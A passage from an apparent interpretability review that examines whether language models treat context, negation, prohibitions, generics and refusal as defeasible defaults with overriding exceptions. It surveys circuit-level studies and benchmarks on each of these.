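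L10H7 and L11H10, the copy suppressors discussed earlier, made up almost 70% of the total contribution from heads that favoured the true answer. In the Polish example, they would attend to "London" and lower its logit, without specifically raising the logit of "Warsaw". Ortu and colleagues conclude that facts prevail mainly because the model suppresses the falsehood. When they multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by 5 in GPT-2 Small, the true answer won in 50% of cases instead of 4%. Removing both heads lowered the figure from 4.13% to 0.65%. In Pythia-6.9B, multiplying the attention of three heads in the same way raised it from 30% to 50%.

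If we read this as a defeasible default, copying is the default, the falsehood of the statement is the exception, and these heads are the suppressor. The second of the five tests is whether the suppressor responds to the exception. Campregher and colleagues considered whether the heads suppress words that conflict with the model's stored facts or suppress copying of any kind. Their experiment with true statements, discussed earlier, favours general suppression, so the heads fail the test, at least at the boosted strengths the researchers used.

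Even if the heads suppress any copy, strengthening them could make answers more truthful. The simplest explanation is that the copied word was false in every prompt, so suppressing it helped whichever answer came second. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, noticed that many prompts ask which company makes a product whose name includes the company, such as the Nintendo DS Lite, so the true answer could also be copied. Campregher and colleagues found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the true answer in this way. When they multiplied the heads' attention by 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts but on only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one.

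The Polish prompt belongs to the harder group, since "Poland" doesn't contain "Warsaw". Some of the apparent recall in GPT-2 Small may therefore be copying from a different part of the prompt. Pythia-6.9B shows clearer signs of real recall. The gap between the two groups was much smaller, and strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40% on prompts without the hint.

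### How much depends on the form of the prompt

Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main results in both models after correcting the dataset. It was supposed to contain only facts that the model recalls without the false statement, but GPT-2 Small's top prediction was the true answer for just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so they filtered the prompts again. They then kept the false statement but replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What is the capital of Poland?"

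| GPT-2 Small | True | False | True as share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 304 | 5,794 | 5.0% |
| Repeated sentence, heads strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 46.2% |
| Question | 2,158 | 2,171 | 49.8% |
| Question, heads strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 94.0% |

Phrasing the prompt as a question raised the share of true answers about as much as strengthening the two suppressing heads did. The comparison is inexact because the question set was filtered further and included some additional prompts. The 94.0% figure excludes about 1,400 prompts on which the model gave some other answer. But across all 4,329 questions, true answers rose from 50% to 64%.

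Much of the falsehood's advantage in the original prompts therefore came from verbatim repetition, which induction heads continue whatever the sentence is about. Campregher and colleagues also found that the results depended on wording. Unmodified GPT-2 gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts when both sentences had the usual form. The count rose to 2,186 when only the first sentence began with "Consider", and fell to 10 when both sentences began with "Many people know".

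Changing the first word of the prompt had less effect. The share of true answers was 6.4% with "Assess" instead of "Redefine", and 3.4% with "Fact Check". If the model treated the opening as a warning about the statement, it should have been more sceptical after "Fact Check", though Dotsinski and colleagues point out that journalists also use this heading for claims that turned out to be supported.

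Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, had no equally influential pair of suppressing heads. Switching off its strongest copying head or strengthening two heads that favour the fact raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The effect may be spread over more heads, or the logit lens may fail to find the important ones.

### Heads that change sides

The earlier studies sort heads by which answer they support. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe memory heads and context heads in later layers, whose outputs conflict when memory and context differ. They report that pruning one kind increased the use of memory by 44.0%, and pruning the other increased the use of context by 38.5%. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they found that their method carried over to other models, relations and prompt formats.

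Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, argue that separate labels for memory and context heads are misleading because the two sources are in superposition. According to Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, Li and colleagues found that a head can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. They also found that the effects of several interventions aren't necessarily additive.

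Campregher and colleagues found heads that supported the copied falsehood on some subjects and the true answer on others. In Pythia-6.9B, head L24H5 supported the falsehood when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset was close to zero, so it would have been missed in a study of averages alone. A fixed set of weights could explain this case, because the words that L24H5 promotes are almost all connected with English-speaking Commonwealth countries, and a head that always promoted such words would help whichever answer was among them. This explanation is harder to apply to a switch caused by a slight change in the degree of conflict, because the candidate answers need not have changed.

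Non-additive effects are evidence against a simple sum if researchers measure logits, but not if they measure only answer rates. Suppose the logit for "London" is 3 higher than the logit for "Warsaw", and each of two interventions raises the "Warsaw" logit by 2. Either intervention alone leaves "London" ahead, but together they put "Warsaw" ahead. The answer changes only when the interventions are combined, even though their effects on the logits add exactly.

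Non-additivity in the logits would count more heavily against the weighted-sum reading, which requires each cue to keep roughly the same weight when the other cues change. The direct contributions on any one prompt would still add up, because the residual stream sums the components' outputs. Self-repair between L10H7 and L11H10 is one example of non-additivity, since it makes the effect of removing both heads larger than the sum of their separate effects.

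None of this confirms the default reading, which predicts that the exception reduces the default's influence but the default has no comparable effect on the exception. Heads that swap roles after a small change in the prompt don't show this pattern. The evidence suggests that the weight given to each source depends on context, which leaves open whether either source has priority.

### What decides the winner

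Which answer the model gives depends partly on how often the names involved appear in its training data. Yu and colleagues counted them in the Pile, on which the Pythia models were trained. The more often the country appeared, the more likely the model was to give the memorised capital. Models were also more likely to give the city in the prompt if it was obscure, such as Palikir, than if it was common, such as Beijing. When the researchers reversed the memory head's output, these frequency effects disappeared, so the head may account for much of the advantage that common facts have.

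Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on 31 models from four families, using a general measure of word frequency because most developers don't publish their training data. The country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of the models. Pythia-2.8B gave the memorised capital 18% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 80% for the most common tenth. Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, showed no such trend. It may have been trained on so much text that it stores even rare capitals firmly, or the frequency measure may match its training data poorly.

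Larger models generally relied more on memory, but wording could matter more than size. Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital over the one in the prompt in 0% of cases in the question format and 95% when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The change in wording alters neither the stored fact nor the one stated in the prompt, so a fixed weighting of memory against context can't explain both results.

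Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five chat models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and used the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject as a measure of popularity. When a false statement came directly before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time. When the model had first answered the question itself and then met the statement, it followed it 85.1% of the time, and popularity now made a difference. Jeripity Venkata fitted this relation for each model:

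log(odds of following the statement) = a + β · log(page views + 1)

The estimates of β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50. Each increase of 1 in the logarithm of popularity multiplies the odds of following the false statement by e^β, a drop of 31% to 40%. If these are natural logarithms, an increase of 1 means about 2.7 times as many page views. With Claude's β of −0.39, ten times as many views would multiply the odds by 0.41, reducing a 90% chance of following the statement to 79%.

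The result was weakest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it depended on how the analysis treated answers that matched neither source. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between the two set-ups to the model having committed to an answer. But the prompt in the second set-up also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which could explain some of the difference.

Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the false statement essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. The two conflicting defaults include no principle for choosing between them, and an instruction of this kind supplies one.

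### Adding support to either side

The fifth test is whether ordinary support for the default can overturn the exception. Either the stored fact or the context could be the default, so the test has to be run in both directions.

Suppose first that the stored fact is the default and the statement in the prompt is the exception. Anything that makes the fact better known then supports the default. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement for 84.6% of the least popular subjects but 53.8% of the most popular. This looks like a balance of evidence, and a weighted sum predicts it. The equation above has the form of a weighted sum, but fitting it assumes that form and doesn't confirm it.

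The average could also change gradually with popularity even if the outcome for each fact were all-or-nothing. The model might always keep some stored facts when the context contradicts them and always give up others, with popular facts more often among those it keeps. These figures can't rule this out because they compare different facts with one another.

The opposite assignment, with copying as the default and knowledge of the true capital as the exception, allows a better experiment because researchers can add support for copying without changing the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the false statement before asking the question. With one copy, Pythia-2.8B preferred the city in the prompt 29% of the time. With two, every Pythia model they tested preferred it between 85% and 97% of the time, and further copies added little. Under this assignment, the result clearly fails the fifth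 test, because knowledge that overrode one copy on most prompts usually failed to override two.

Repeating the statement that London is the capital of Poland adds almost no evidence for it if both copies come from the same writer. The feathers in the penguin example likewise add no new information, though a sum counts them again. Repetition does make it clearer that "London" is the expected answer within this text, so a reader who thinks the task is about the text could reasonably change their answer. But for that reader, one plain statement should already have been enough.

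The instructions come closer to strict priority. When the models were told to use only the document, the subject's popularity made no visible difference. But they followed the document almost every time, so the instruction may just have outweighed every stored fact in the sample. When they were told to use their own knowledge, popularity still mattered. DeepSeek V3 followed the false statement for 76.5% of the least popular subjects and 39.4% of the most popular. At least in that model, the instruction increased reliance on stored knowledge without giving it absolute priority.

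## Stated exceptions: negation, generic rules and irregular forms

Sometimes the text itself marks the exception, unlike in "All's fair in love and", where nothing indicates that copying would be a mistake. A question may contain the word "not", an instruction may forbid a word, or a passage may state that birds fly and then add that Tweety doesn't. With irregular verbs, the language marks the exception, since no general rule turns "go" into "went". Stated exceptions are convenient for experiments because a researcher can add or remove a single word and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

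### Models that register "not" and still answer wrongly

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The word "amphibian" suggests "frog", but a correct answer would be something like "dog". They paired each prompt with a positive version that replaces "not" with "indeed". With 162 questions in four phrasings each, they had 648 pairs. They tested six base models (not tuned to follow instructions) with roughly 7 billion parameters each. A model was right if it gave the correct answer a higher logit than the one incorrect alternative, so guessing would score 50%.

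| Model | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

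Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which "not" moves the logit difference in the right direction. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 5 on the positive prompt and by 1 on the negated one. The pair counts as sensitive, although the model still prefers "frog". Because the measure ignores the size of the shift, it shows that "not" nearly always affects the output, but not that the effect is large enough to change which word the model prefers.

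The last column comes from an ablation in which Zhou and colleagues let the current token attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which carries no useful information. They applied this restriction from a chosen layer to the end of the model, and accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers report the best starting layer for each model, judged on the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong. But accuracy on positive prompts was already close to its normal level by that layer, so the late attention contributed little that was useful. Zhou and colleagues call the heads responsible shortcut heads, because they promote words that tend to occur near "amphibian" whether or not the prompt negates it.

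The third of the five tests therefore supports a default here, because the cause of the wrong answer is still active on the negated prompt and blocking it helps. However, the default is only an association. Tweety the penguin is still a bird, but no one has claimed that the animal in the prompt is an amphibian, so a logician would not say that "not" withdraws a conclusion.

Across OLMo-2 checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then rose and levelled off, a pattern similar to that of the name task in the section on training. The model was already sensitive to "not" early on, so the association seems to have become stronger than a weak existing response to negation.

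### Suppressing gases or constructing "not a gas"

When a model recalls the capital of Poland, it can add up the evidence from "Poland" and "capital". The word "not" provides no such evidence by itself, because it doesn't favour any particular animal or substance. Adding fixed contributions from "not" and "amphibian" therefore can't give the right answer in general, so some component has to combine the two words first.

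Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model might handle a negation such as "not an amphibian". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes animals in general and then suppresses amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which promotes suitable answers directly.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention in the early layers copies information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier could use the information there to tell negated from positive prompts almost perfectly. Attention in the middle layers then carries the result to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Blocking attention at the last position around layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Blocking it around layer 17 raised accuracy, because the shortcut heads are there.

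To see what the middle layers contribute, the researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer from 10 to 18. When the prompt said "not a gas", the output promoted "solid". For "not in Asia" it promoted "America", and for places not near the ocean, "inland". The researchers then used another language model to check the ten words that each layer promoted most. In over 80% of examples, it found a word related to "not Y", where Y is the negated concept, in at least one layer. Among the words that the layers lowered most, it found one related to Y in over 30% of examples, such as "Europeans" when Y was "Europe". Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14.

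Construction supports the combined-condition reading and weakens the objection that this reading can't explain exceptions introduced in the prompt. If attention can combine "not" with whatever concept follows it, the model doesn't need a stored feature for every combination. It is unclear how general this ability is, since the prompts used familiar categories and "solid" is a familiar opposite of "gas". A model may have learned many such opposites one by one.

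The gap between 80% and 30% is weaker evidence than it looks. An example counts if even one of the ninety words examined is suitable, and far more words are incompatible with being a gas than are closely related to gases, so construction is easier to find. The lens also detects suppression only when a layer directly lowers a word's score. If a head stopped reading "amphibian", it would give "frog" less support without lowering any word's score, and this count would miss it.

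Zhou and colleagues also looked at the MLP layers that follow, using features from a sparse autoencoder. Given a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature at layer 21 promotes "Windows" and ".exe". The words that such features lower were mostly uninterpretable, which again favours construction. But they inspected only 20 examples by hand, and found interpretable promoting features for 8 of them.

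However the model builds the right answer, the shortcut heads still support the wrong one. When the model constructs the answer, "frog" competes with "dog" instead of being cancelled. An account based only on combined conditions omits the default, which persists and often wins.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, reach a different view of the balance between construction and suppression. They built 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing benchmarks, with and without a negation, and tested eight models. Most were more recent than those of Zhou and colleagues, and all were chat models or similar. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without the negation. When the negation was added, the models changed their answer between 28.9% (Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct) and 62.6% (Gemma 3-27B)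 of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 48.0% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 60.3%. Otherwise the models repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Few people ask such questions, so a model may sometimes treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. When models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

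The detailed analysis concerns Gemma 3-12B, on questions where it successfully gave an alternative. "Not" shifts the representation at the last position in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this direction at layer 24 raised the share of questions on which the model went back to its original answer from 4.6% to 41.8%. After that layer, Yoon and colleagues found three changes:

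- Some attention heads read the word that leads to the original answer ("Spain") less than usual.
- Others read the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of") more than usual.
- Certain MLP neurons promote a favoured candidate of that kind, such as "Paris".

The first change is undercutting, as with the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small. In one of the Gemma heads, average attention to the words leading to the answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the negation succeeded. The word "Spain" still carries much the same information, and the main change is that it receives less attention. Counting lowered words would not detect this kind of suppression.

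To test whether these components matter, the researchers ran the negated question but set selected components back to their values from the plain question. They measured the gap g between the log-probabilities of the alternative and the original answer. The effect of the intervention is

shift = (g with "not" − g after restoring) / (g with "not" − g without "not")

A shift of 0% leaves the negation's effect intact, and a shift of 100% removes it. If the gap were +2 with "not" and −8 without it (invented values), a shift of 21.4% would lower it to about −0.1, just enough to put "Madrid" ahead.

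| Restored components | Gemma 3-12B | Random components | Gemma 3-4B | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 21.4% | 2.1% | 29.5% | 12.0% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% | 22.0% | −0.3% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% | 36.5% | 12.0% |

In Gemma 3-12B, the selected heads clearly do far more than random ones. The contrast is weaker in the 4-billion-parameter model, where restoring random heads undid 12% of the effect. Neither model's figure for the selected heads measures suppression alone, because Yoon and colleagues chose the five heads whose attention changed most, and some of these mainly support the kind of answer. When they restored only what the head described above reads from the words leading to the answer, the shift was just 0.8%.

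The neurons also suppress answers, despite the label "promote". Doubling the change that "not" causes in them lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.26 and that of the alternative by 1.06, so the alternative became more likely relative to the original mainly because the original fell further.

### Where the two accounts of negation differ

Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues agree that information about "not" reaches the last position through other words in the prompt, that attention in the middle layers passes it on, and that the model both suppresses the original answer and promotes others. They also agree that the model sometimes fails even though it has registered the negation.

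The two accounts differ on which alternatives the model promotes. In Zhou and colleagues' account, "solid" comes from a representation of "not a gas", so the alternative depends on what the prompt excludes. In Gemma 3-12B, the neurons tend to favour the same candidates within a category whatever the original answer was. "Paris" seems to be a fallback for questions about cities, which the model reaches without working out which cities are not Madrid. That is closer to one default replacing another than to a combined condition. It also predicts failures when the fallback is the answer that the question excludes. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their most frequent answer to negated questions.

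The choice of questions may explain much of this. "Not a gas" has familiar opposites, but "not the capital of Spain" applies to almost everything and has no natural opposite. A model could construct a negated representation for the first and give a default answer for the second. The studies also used different models, and Yoon and colleagues analysed the mechanism only on questions where it had worked.

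The two papers also explain failures differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to shortcut heads, which are separate from the components that handle negation, while Yoon and colleagues think those components are often too weak. When Gemma 3-12B repeated its original answer despite the negation, the head described above still paid less attention to the words leading to that answer, but the average fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Removing what five such heads read from those words left the original answer in place 94.9% of the time. Doubling the neurons' changes reduced this to 58.6%, so intervening on the neurons rescued more failed negations than intervening on the heads.

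### Confidence makes the exception weaker

The most informative result for the default reading is that the more confident the models were in their original answer, the more often they repeated it when the question was negated. Confidence should have the opposite effect, since someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should be equally certain that it is the wrong answer to the negated question.

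This resembles a failure on the fifth test. It would also be expected from a weighted sum, because a fixed effect from "not" is less likely to outweigh strong support for an answer. But like the earlier figures on popular facts, the result comes from comparing different questions, and the strength of the relation varied between models.

Confidence and failure go together, but Yoon and colleagues didn't find the cause in the heads they examined. If strong retrieval overwhelms the negation, the heads that read "Spain" should support the original answer more on questions where negation fails. In three of four models, any difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and in the fourth, Gemma 3-4B, support was lower when negation failed.

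They nevertheless used the pattern to design a training method that corrects the model more strongly where it was more confident. After this training, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer on 96.6% of questions from the benchmark used for training, up from 58.1%, and on 85.0% of questions from the other five, up from 46.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers raised the first figure just as much, but the model then kept repeating the same few answers. Its diversity score, the share of answers other than the most common one, fell from 90.9% to 8.0%. These gains don't show that "not" has gained strict priority, because a weighted sum would improve in the same way if its weights were better.

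Negation does better on the remaining tests than copy suppression did in GPT-2. The heads and neurons respond to the exception itself, since the paired questions differ only in the negation. Removing their response partly brings back the default. After the researchers restored both the heads and the neurons, Gemma 3-12B returned to its original answer on 56.3% of the questions where it had avoided that answer. This fits an undercutter of limited strength that the default can outweigh.

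### Instructions to avoid a word

An instruction such as "do not mention white bears" also names the thing to exclude, but leaves the model free to write about anything else. The title of *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) refers to a psychological experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati gave models tasks such as describing an arctic environment, covering 17 concepts and 136 contexts. In each context, they asked for the concept, forbade it, forbade a description of it, forbade something unrelated, or added no instruction.

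When told not to mention the concept, Llama-3.1-8B never mentioned it explicitly, compared with 48.3% of the time when the prompt asked for it. The fairer comparison is with prompts that added nothing, where the concept came up only 10.0% of the time. The default was therefore weak, and the description could include many other things. That may be why the models succeed here so much more easily than with "What is not the capital of Spain?", where one answer is much more likely than the others.

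The forbidden concept was still detectable inside the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect each concept in the residual stream. The probes' scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when the prompt forbade it, and lowest when the prompt didn't mention it. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT showed the same order for prompts that forbade a description of the concept. These results fall short of a full white-bear effect, in which forbidding a concept would make it more active than asking for it.

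Some of this is unsurprising. When the researchers averaged activations over the whole prompt, the average included the activations for the words "white bear", and the concept was easy to detect through nearly all the layers. At the last token alone, the difference between forbidden and absent concepts peaked at layer 3 and then faded. Forbidding a description such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" leaves out the name but still tells the model what to avoid.

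The researchers also measured how similar in meaning the model's texts were to the forbidden concept. Texts written under a prohibition were slightly more similar to the concept than texts written without one, with an average difference of 0.012. For example, when a prompt forbade self-harm as a topic, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational, and it doesn't distinguish between the two readings. A trace of "white bear" might be a suppressed default, or it might equally be part of a combined condition such as "write about the Arctic without white bears", which a model can't represent without representing white bears in some form. The fourth test would help distinguish them. If removing some component made the model mention the bear more often than it does without any instruction, the instruction would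 have been suppressing a concept that it had also made more likely. If mentions only returned to about 10%, the model would only have stopped following the instruction.

In all three studies, information about the excluded concept remains in the model after it has processed the exclusion. Only the two negation studies intervened on components to show which ones influence the answer.

### Generic rules and stated exceptions

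Generics are sentences such as "Birds fly" that express a general tendency without specifying how many cases it covers. English speakers usually state defaults this way. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics, including the penguin case. For each pattern, they wrote 20 ordinary examples and 20 about invented kinds, such as "Zarpies live in the ocean". The models had to answer yes or no when asked whether a conclusion could reasonably be inferred.

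Their results for seven of the simpler patterns, averaged over all the models, show when a default still holds after a further statement. The sentences below illustrate each pattern.

| What the model reads after the rule | Question | Right answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird | Does Tweety fly? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Tweety is a bird. Tweety doesn't fly | Does Tweety fly? | No | 87.0% |
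| Tweety is a bird. Tweety is a sparrow | Does Tweety fly? | Yes | 75.8% |
| Whales swim. Tweety is a bird | Does Tweety fly? | Yes | 73.0% |
| Blocks A and B are heavy. A is not on the table | Is B on the table? | Yes | 59.2% |
| The same, and B is red | Is B on the table? | Yes | 60.6% |
| Blocks A and B are heavy. A is possibly an exception | Is B on the table? | Yes | 62.1% |

The rule for the last three rows is "Heavy blocks are located on the table". Models usually withdrew a default when the text stated an exception to it, but they were much less reliable at keeping the default when the exception concerned something else. When told that block A was unusual, models scored about 20 percentage points lower on inferences about block B than on the plain inference in the first row, although the information is almost irrelevant to block B.

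The high score in the second row may overstate what the models can do. The premises include the fact that Tweety doesn't fly, so a model can answer correctly by repeating it. This is also the only row in which the right answer is "no". A model could do well here without working out which individual the exception applies to, if it simply became more likely to answer "no" after a negative statement or a mention of exceptions. Such a model would do badly on the last three rows.

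Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether the conclusion follows deductively, and the results raise doubts about the first row. The conclusion follows from "All birds fly" but not from "Birds fly", because a generic allows exceptions. For the simplest pattern, the models correctly rejected the deduction from the generic only 25.1% of the time. Models that did well on the question about reasonable inference tended to do worse on this one. Either they treat "Birds fly" much like "All birds fly", or they tend to say "yes" to anything that resembles a valid argument.

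These averages cover models released mainly in 2023 and 2024, including some very weak ones. Across 15 uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored about 96%, while seven models were near chance and three well below it. On these patterns, results for invented kinds closely tracked results for familiar ones. This suggests the models apply a general pattern instead of recalling facts about particular birds, as the first test requires. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of the stronger models by 11 points on average. In the errors that Kirkpatrick and Sterken inspected, the models' reasoning sometimes led them to treat an exception as a counterexample to the rule. More recent reasoning models may behave differently.

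None of the 20 patterns covers the fifth test, which adds more and more typical bird features to the description of a penguin. The test would be easy to add in this format, since it needs only extra premises about feathers, wings and a beak.

### Evidence that arrives one piece at a time

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether a model takes back a conclusion when new facts defeat it. A single prompt that contains both the rule and the exception can't test this, because the model never has to change its answer. In *DERELAB*, a program generates conversations in which the model reads some default rules, answers a question, and then receives new facts one at a time, with the same question after each. Some facts support the conclusion, some defeat it and some are irrelevant. Others come from sources that the text ranks by reliability. The program uses a graph of the rules to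 work out the right answer at every turn. All the kinds and properties have invented names such as "Kitylu", so a model can't rely on what it knows about real kinds such as penguins.

The main test set has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. Half of the conversations are hard versions, with more rules and distractions. GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict on 64.3% of the easy default problems and 55.1% of the hard ones. It did much better at passing properties down a hierarchy of categories, scoring 93.0% and 96.6% on the easy versions of two such tasks. Those problems also contain exceptions, but the model mainly has to check whether one of them blocks the path to the category in question.

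Sadhu and colleagues were particularly interested in turns where the model had just answered "yes". They compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the conclusion with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it:

bias gap = accuracy after support − accuracy after defeat

Sadhu and colleagues found a positive gap in nearly all of the nine models they tested, which they interpret as confirmation bias. A simpler possibility is that the models repeat their last answer. After a supporting fact, the right answer is still "yes", so a model that did this would get these turns right and the others wrong. Its earlier "yes" is in the conversation, and copying is one of the strongest tendencies of transformers. Deleting the model's earlier answers from the conversation but keeping the facts would separate the two explanations. If the gap disappeared, the models would have been repeating themselves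 rather than resisting the evidence.

Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. Several models correctly labelled a fact as weakening the conclusion but failed to change their verdict. They resemble the models that still prefer "frog" after "not", in that the contrary evidence has some effect but doesn't decide the answer. DERELAB records only what the models write, so we don't know whether the same kind of mechanism is responsible.

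### Irregular verbs and an older debate

Cognitive scientists argued about defaults in neural networks long before transformers existed, and their main example was the English past tense. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a single network to produce past forms from verb stems. It handled regular and irregular verbs with the same connections and had no explicit rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a detailed critique in 1988. Pinker later defended a theory that combines a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb with a memorised list of irregular forms. In this theory, finding "went" in the list blocks the rule from producing "goed".

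These positions correspond closely to two of the readings of an override. Pinker's theory describes a default with listed exceptions, and blocking works like the inhibitory links in Leitgeb's nets, since it stops the rule from applying without providing evidence against "goed". The single network is closer to a weighted sum, in which each verb resembles regular and irregular verbs to various degrees and the strongest overall pattern determines the past tense. Children's errors are relevant to the fourth test. A child who says "goed" may have failed to retrieve "went", so the rule applied as though there were no exception. But a network that has learned the regular pattern more strongly than the individual verb will make the same error.

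Later work with transformers did not settle the matter. In 2022, Xiaomeng Ma and Lingyu Gao trained transformers on English past tenses and found high accuracy on unseen regular verbs and some success on unseen irregular ones. The models' choices for invented verbs matched people's only weakly. Performance on regular verbs depended mostly on how many different verbs followed the pattern, while performance on irregular verbs depended on how often each verb occurred. This difference would be expected from a rule with a list of exceptions, but a single graded system could also produce it, because many verbs together teach the regular pattern, while "went" has to be learned from its own occurrences.

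No published circuit study appears to trace how a transformer processes an irregular verb or a generic with a stated exception, which logicians and linguists regard as the clearest examples of defaults. Studies of negation have examined mechanisms, but those of generics and inflection seem to have examined only behaviour.

The verb case is more complicated in language models because their vocabularies usually contain common past forms such as "walked" as single tokens, just as they contain "went". A model could therefore retrieve both from memory without using a rule, as the combined-condition reading suggests. Tokenizers split rarer and invented verbs into several tokens, so these verbs are a better place to look for a component that adds "-ed". A researcher who found one could then remove whatever promotes "went" after "Yesterday she" in a sentence about going, and check whether the "-ed"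 component became active and the model began to write "goed".

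## Tracing features: the default "can't answer" response and what switches it off

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku starts from "I can't answer", rather than from a guess, when asked which sport a non-existent person plays. Features for declining to answer are active by default when the model talks to a user, and features for familiar people and topics switch them off. Lindsey and colleagues call arrangements like this "default" circuits and write that contrary evidence can override the default state, which is close to how logicians describe a defeasible conclusion.

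### How an attribution graph is built and tested

The evidence comes from attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Building a graph for one prompt takes four steps:

1. Replace the model's MLP neurons with transcoder features.
2. Run the prompt with the original model's attention patterns, and add a correction, called an error node, wherever the stand-in's activations differ from the original's.
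3. Compute how much each active feature, error node and input token directly adds to or subtracts from each later feature and each output logit.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output, and group features with related meanings by hand.

Because the attention patterns and corrections are fixed, the third step only requires addition. The input to a feature t is

input(t) = constant + Σ strength(s) · weight(s, t), with the sum running over every earlier node s that is active.

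A negative term is an inhibitory connection, and enough inhibition keeps a feature below its threshold.

Lindsey and colleagues test a graph by changing features in the original model. They label and group the features before measuring the results. The procedure holds everything up to a chosen layer at preset values, so effects on features before that layer match the graph's direct effects by construction. Effects on later features are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's output.

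The method can miss a default that an exception has switched off completely. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, computes effects only among active features, error nodes, tokens and outputs, so the default's features don't appear in an ordinary graph. A researcher has to know which missing features to look for. In the Claude study, a question about an unknown person showed which ones these were.

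### One question about two Michaels

Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Pickleball". Pretraining rewards plausible continuations, and a sport is the most plausible one here even if the model has no information about the person. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model responded with an apology and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Fine-tuning had trained it to avoid guessing in the assistant role.

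The graph for the first word of the apology contains two pathways. In one, features related to sport activate features that promote the names of sports. In the other, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. These features receive direct input from features that are active in almost any user-assistant conversation. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names also activate "unknown name" features, which feed the "can't answer" features. The model seems to have two defaults, with the first feeding the second. It treats a name as unfamiliar, and a question as unanswerable, unless something indicates otherwise.

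Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays. Every "can't answer" feature was now weaker or off. Tracing back from these features, they found inhibitory connections from features for known answers and features for known entities. Features specific to Jordan activate both kinds of feature. The Jordan features also support "basketball", as does a general pathway that promotes sports.

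Questions about familiar people are a narrower class than questions in general, so what the model has learned about the narrower class should take precedence, just as a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds.

### Competition for Batkin, suppression for Jordan

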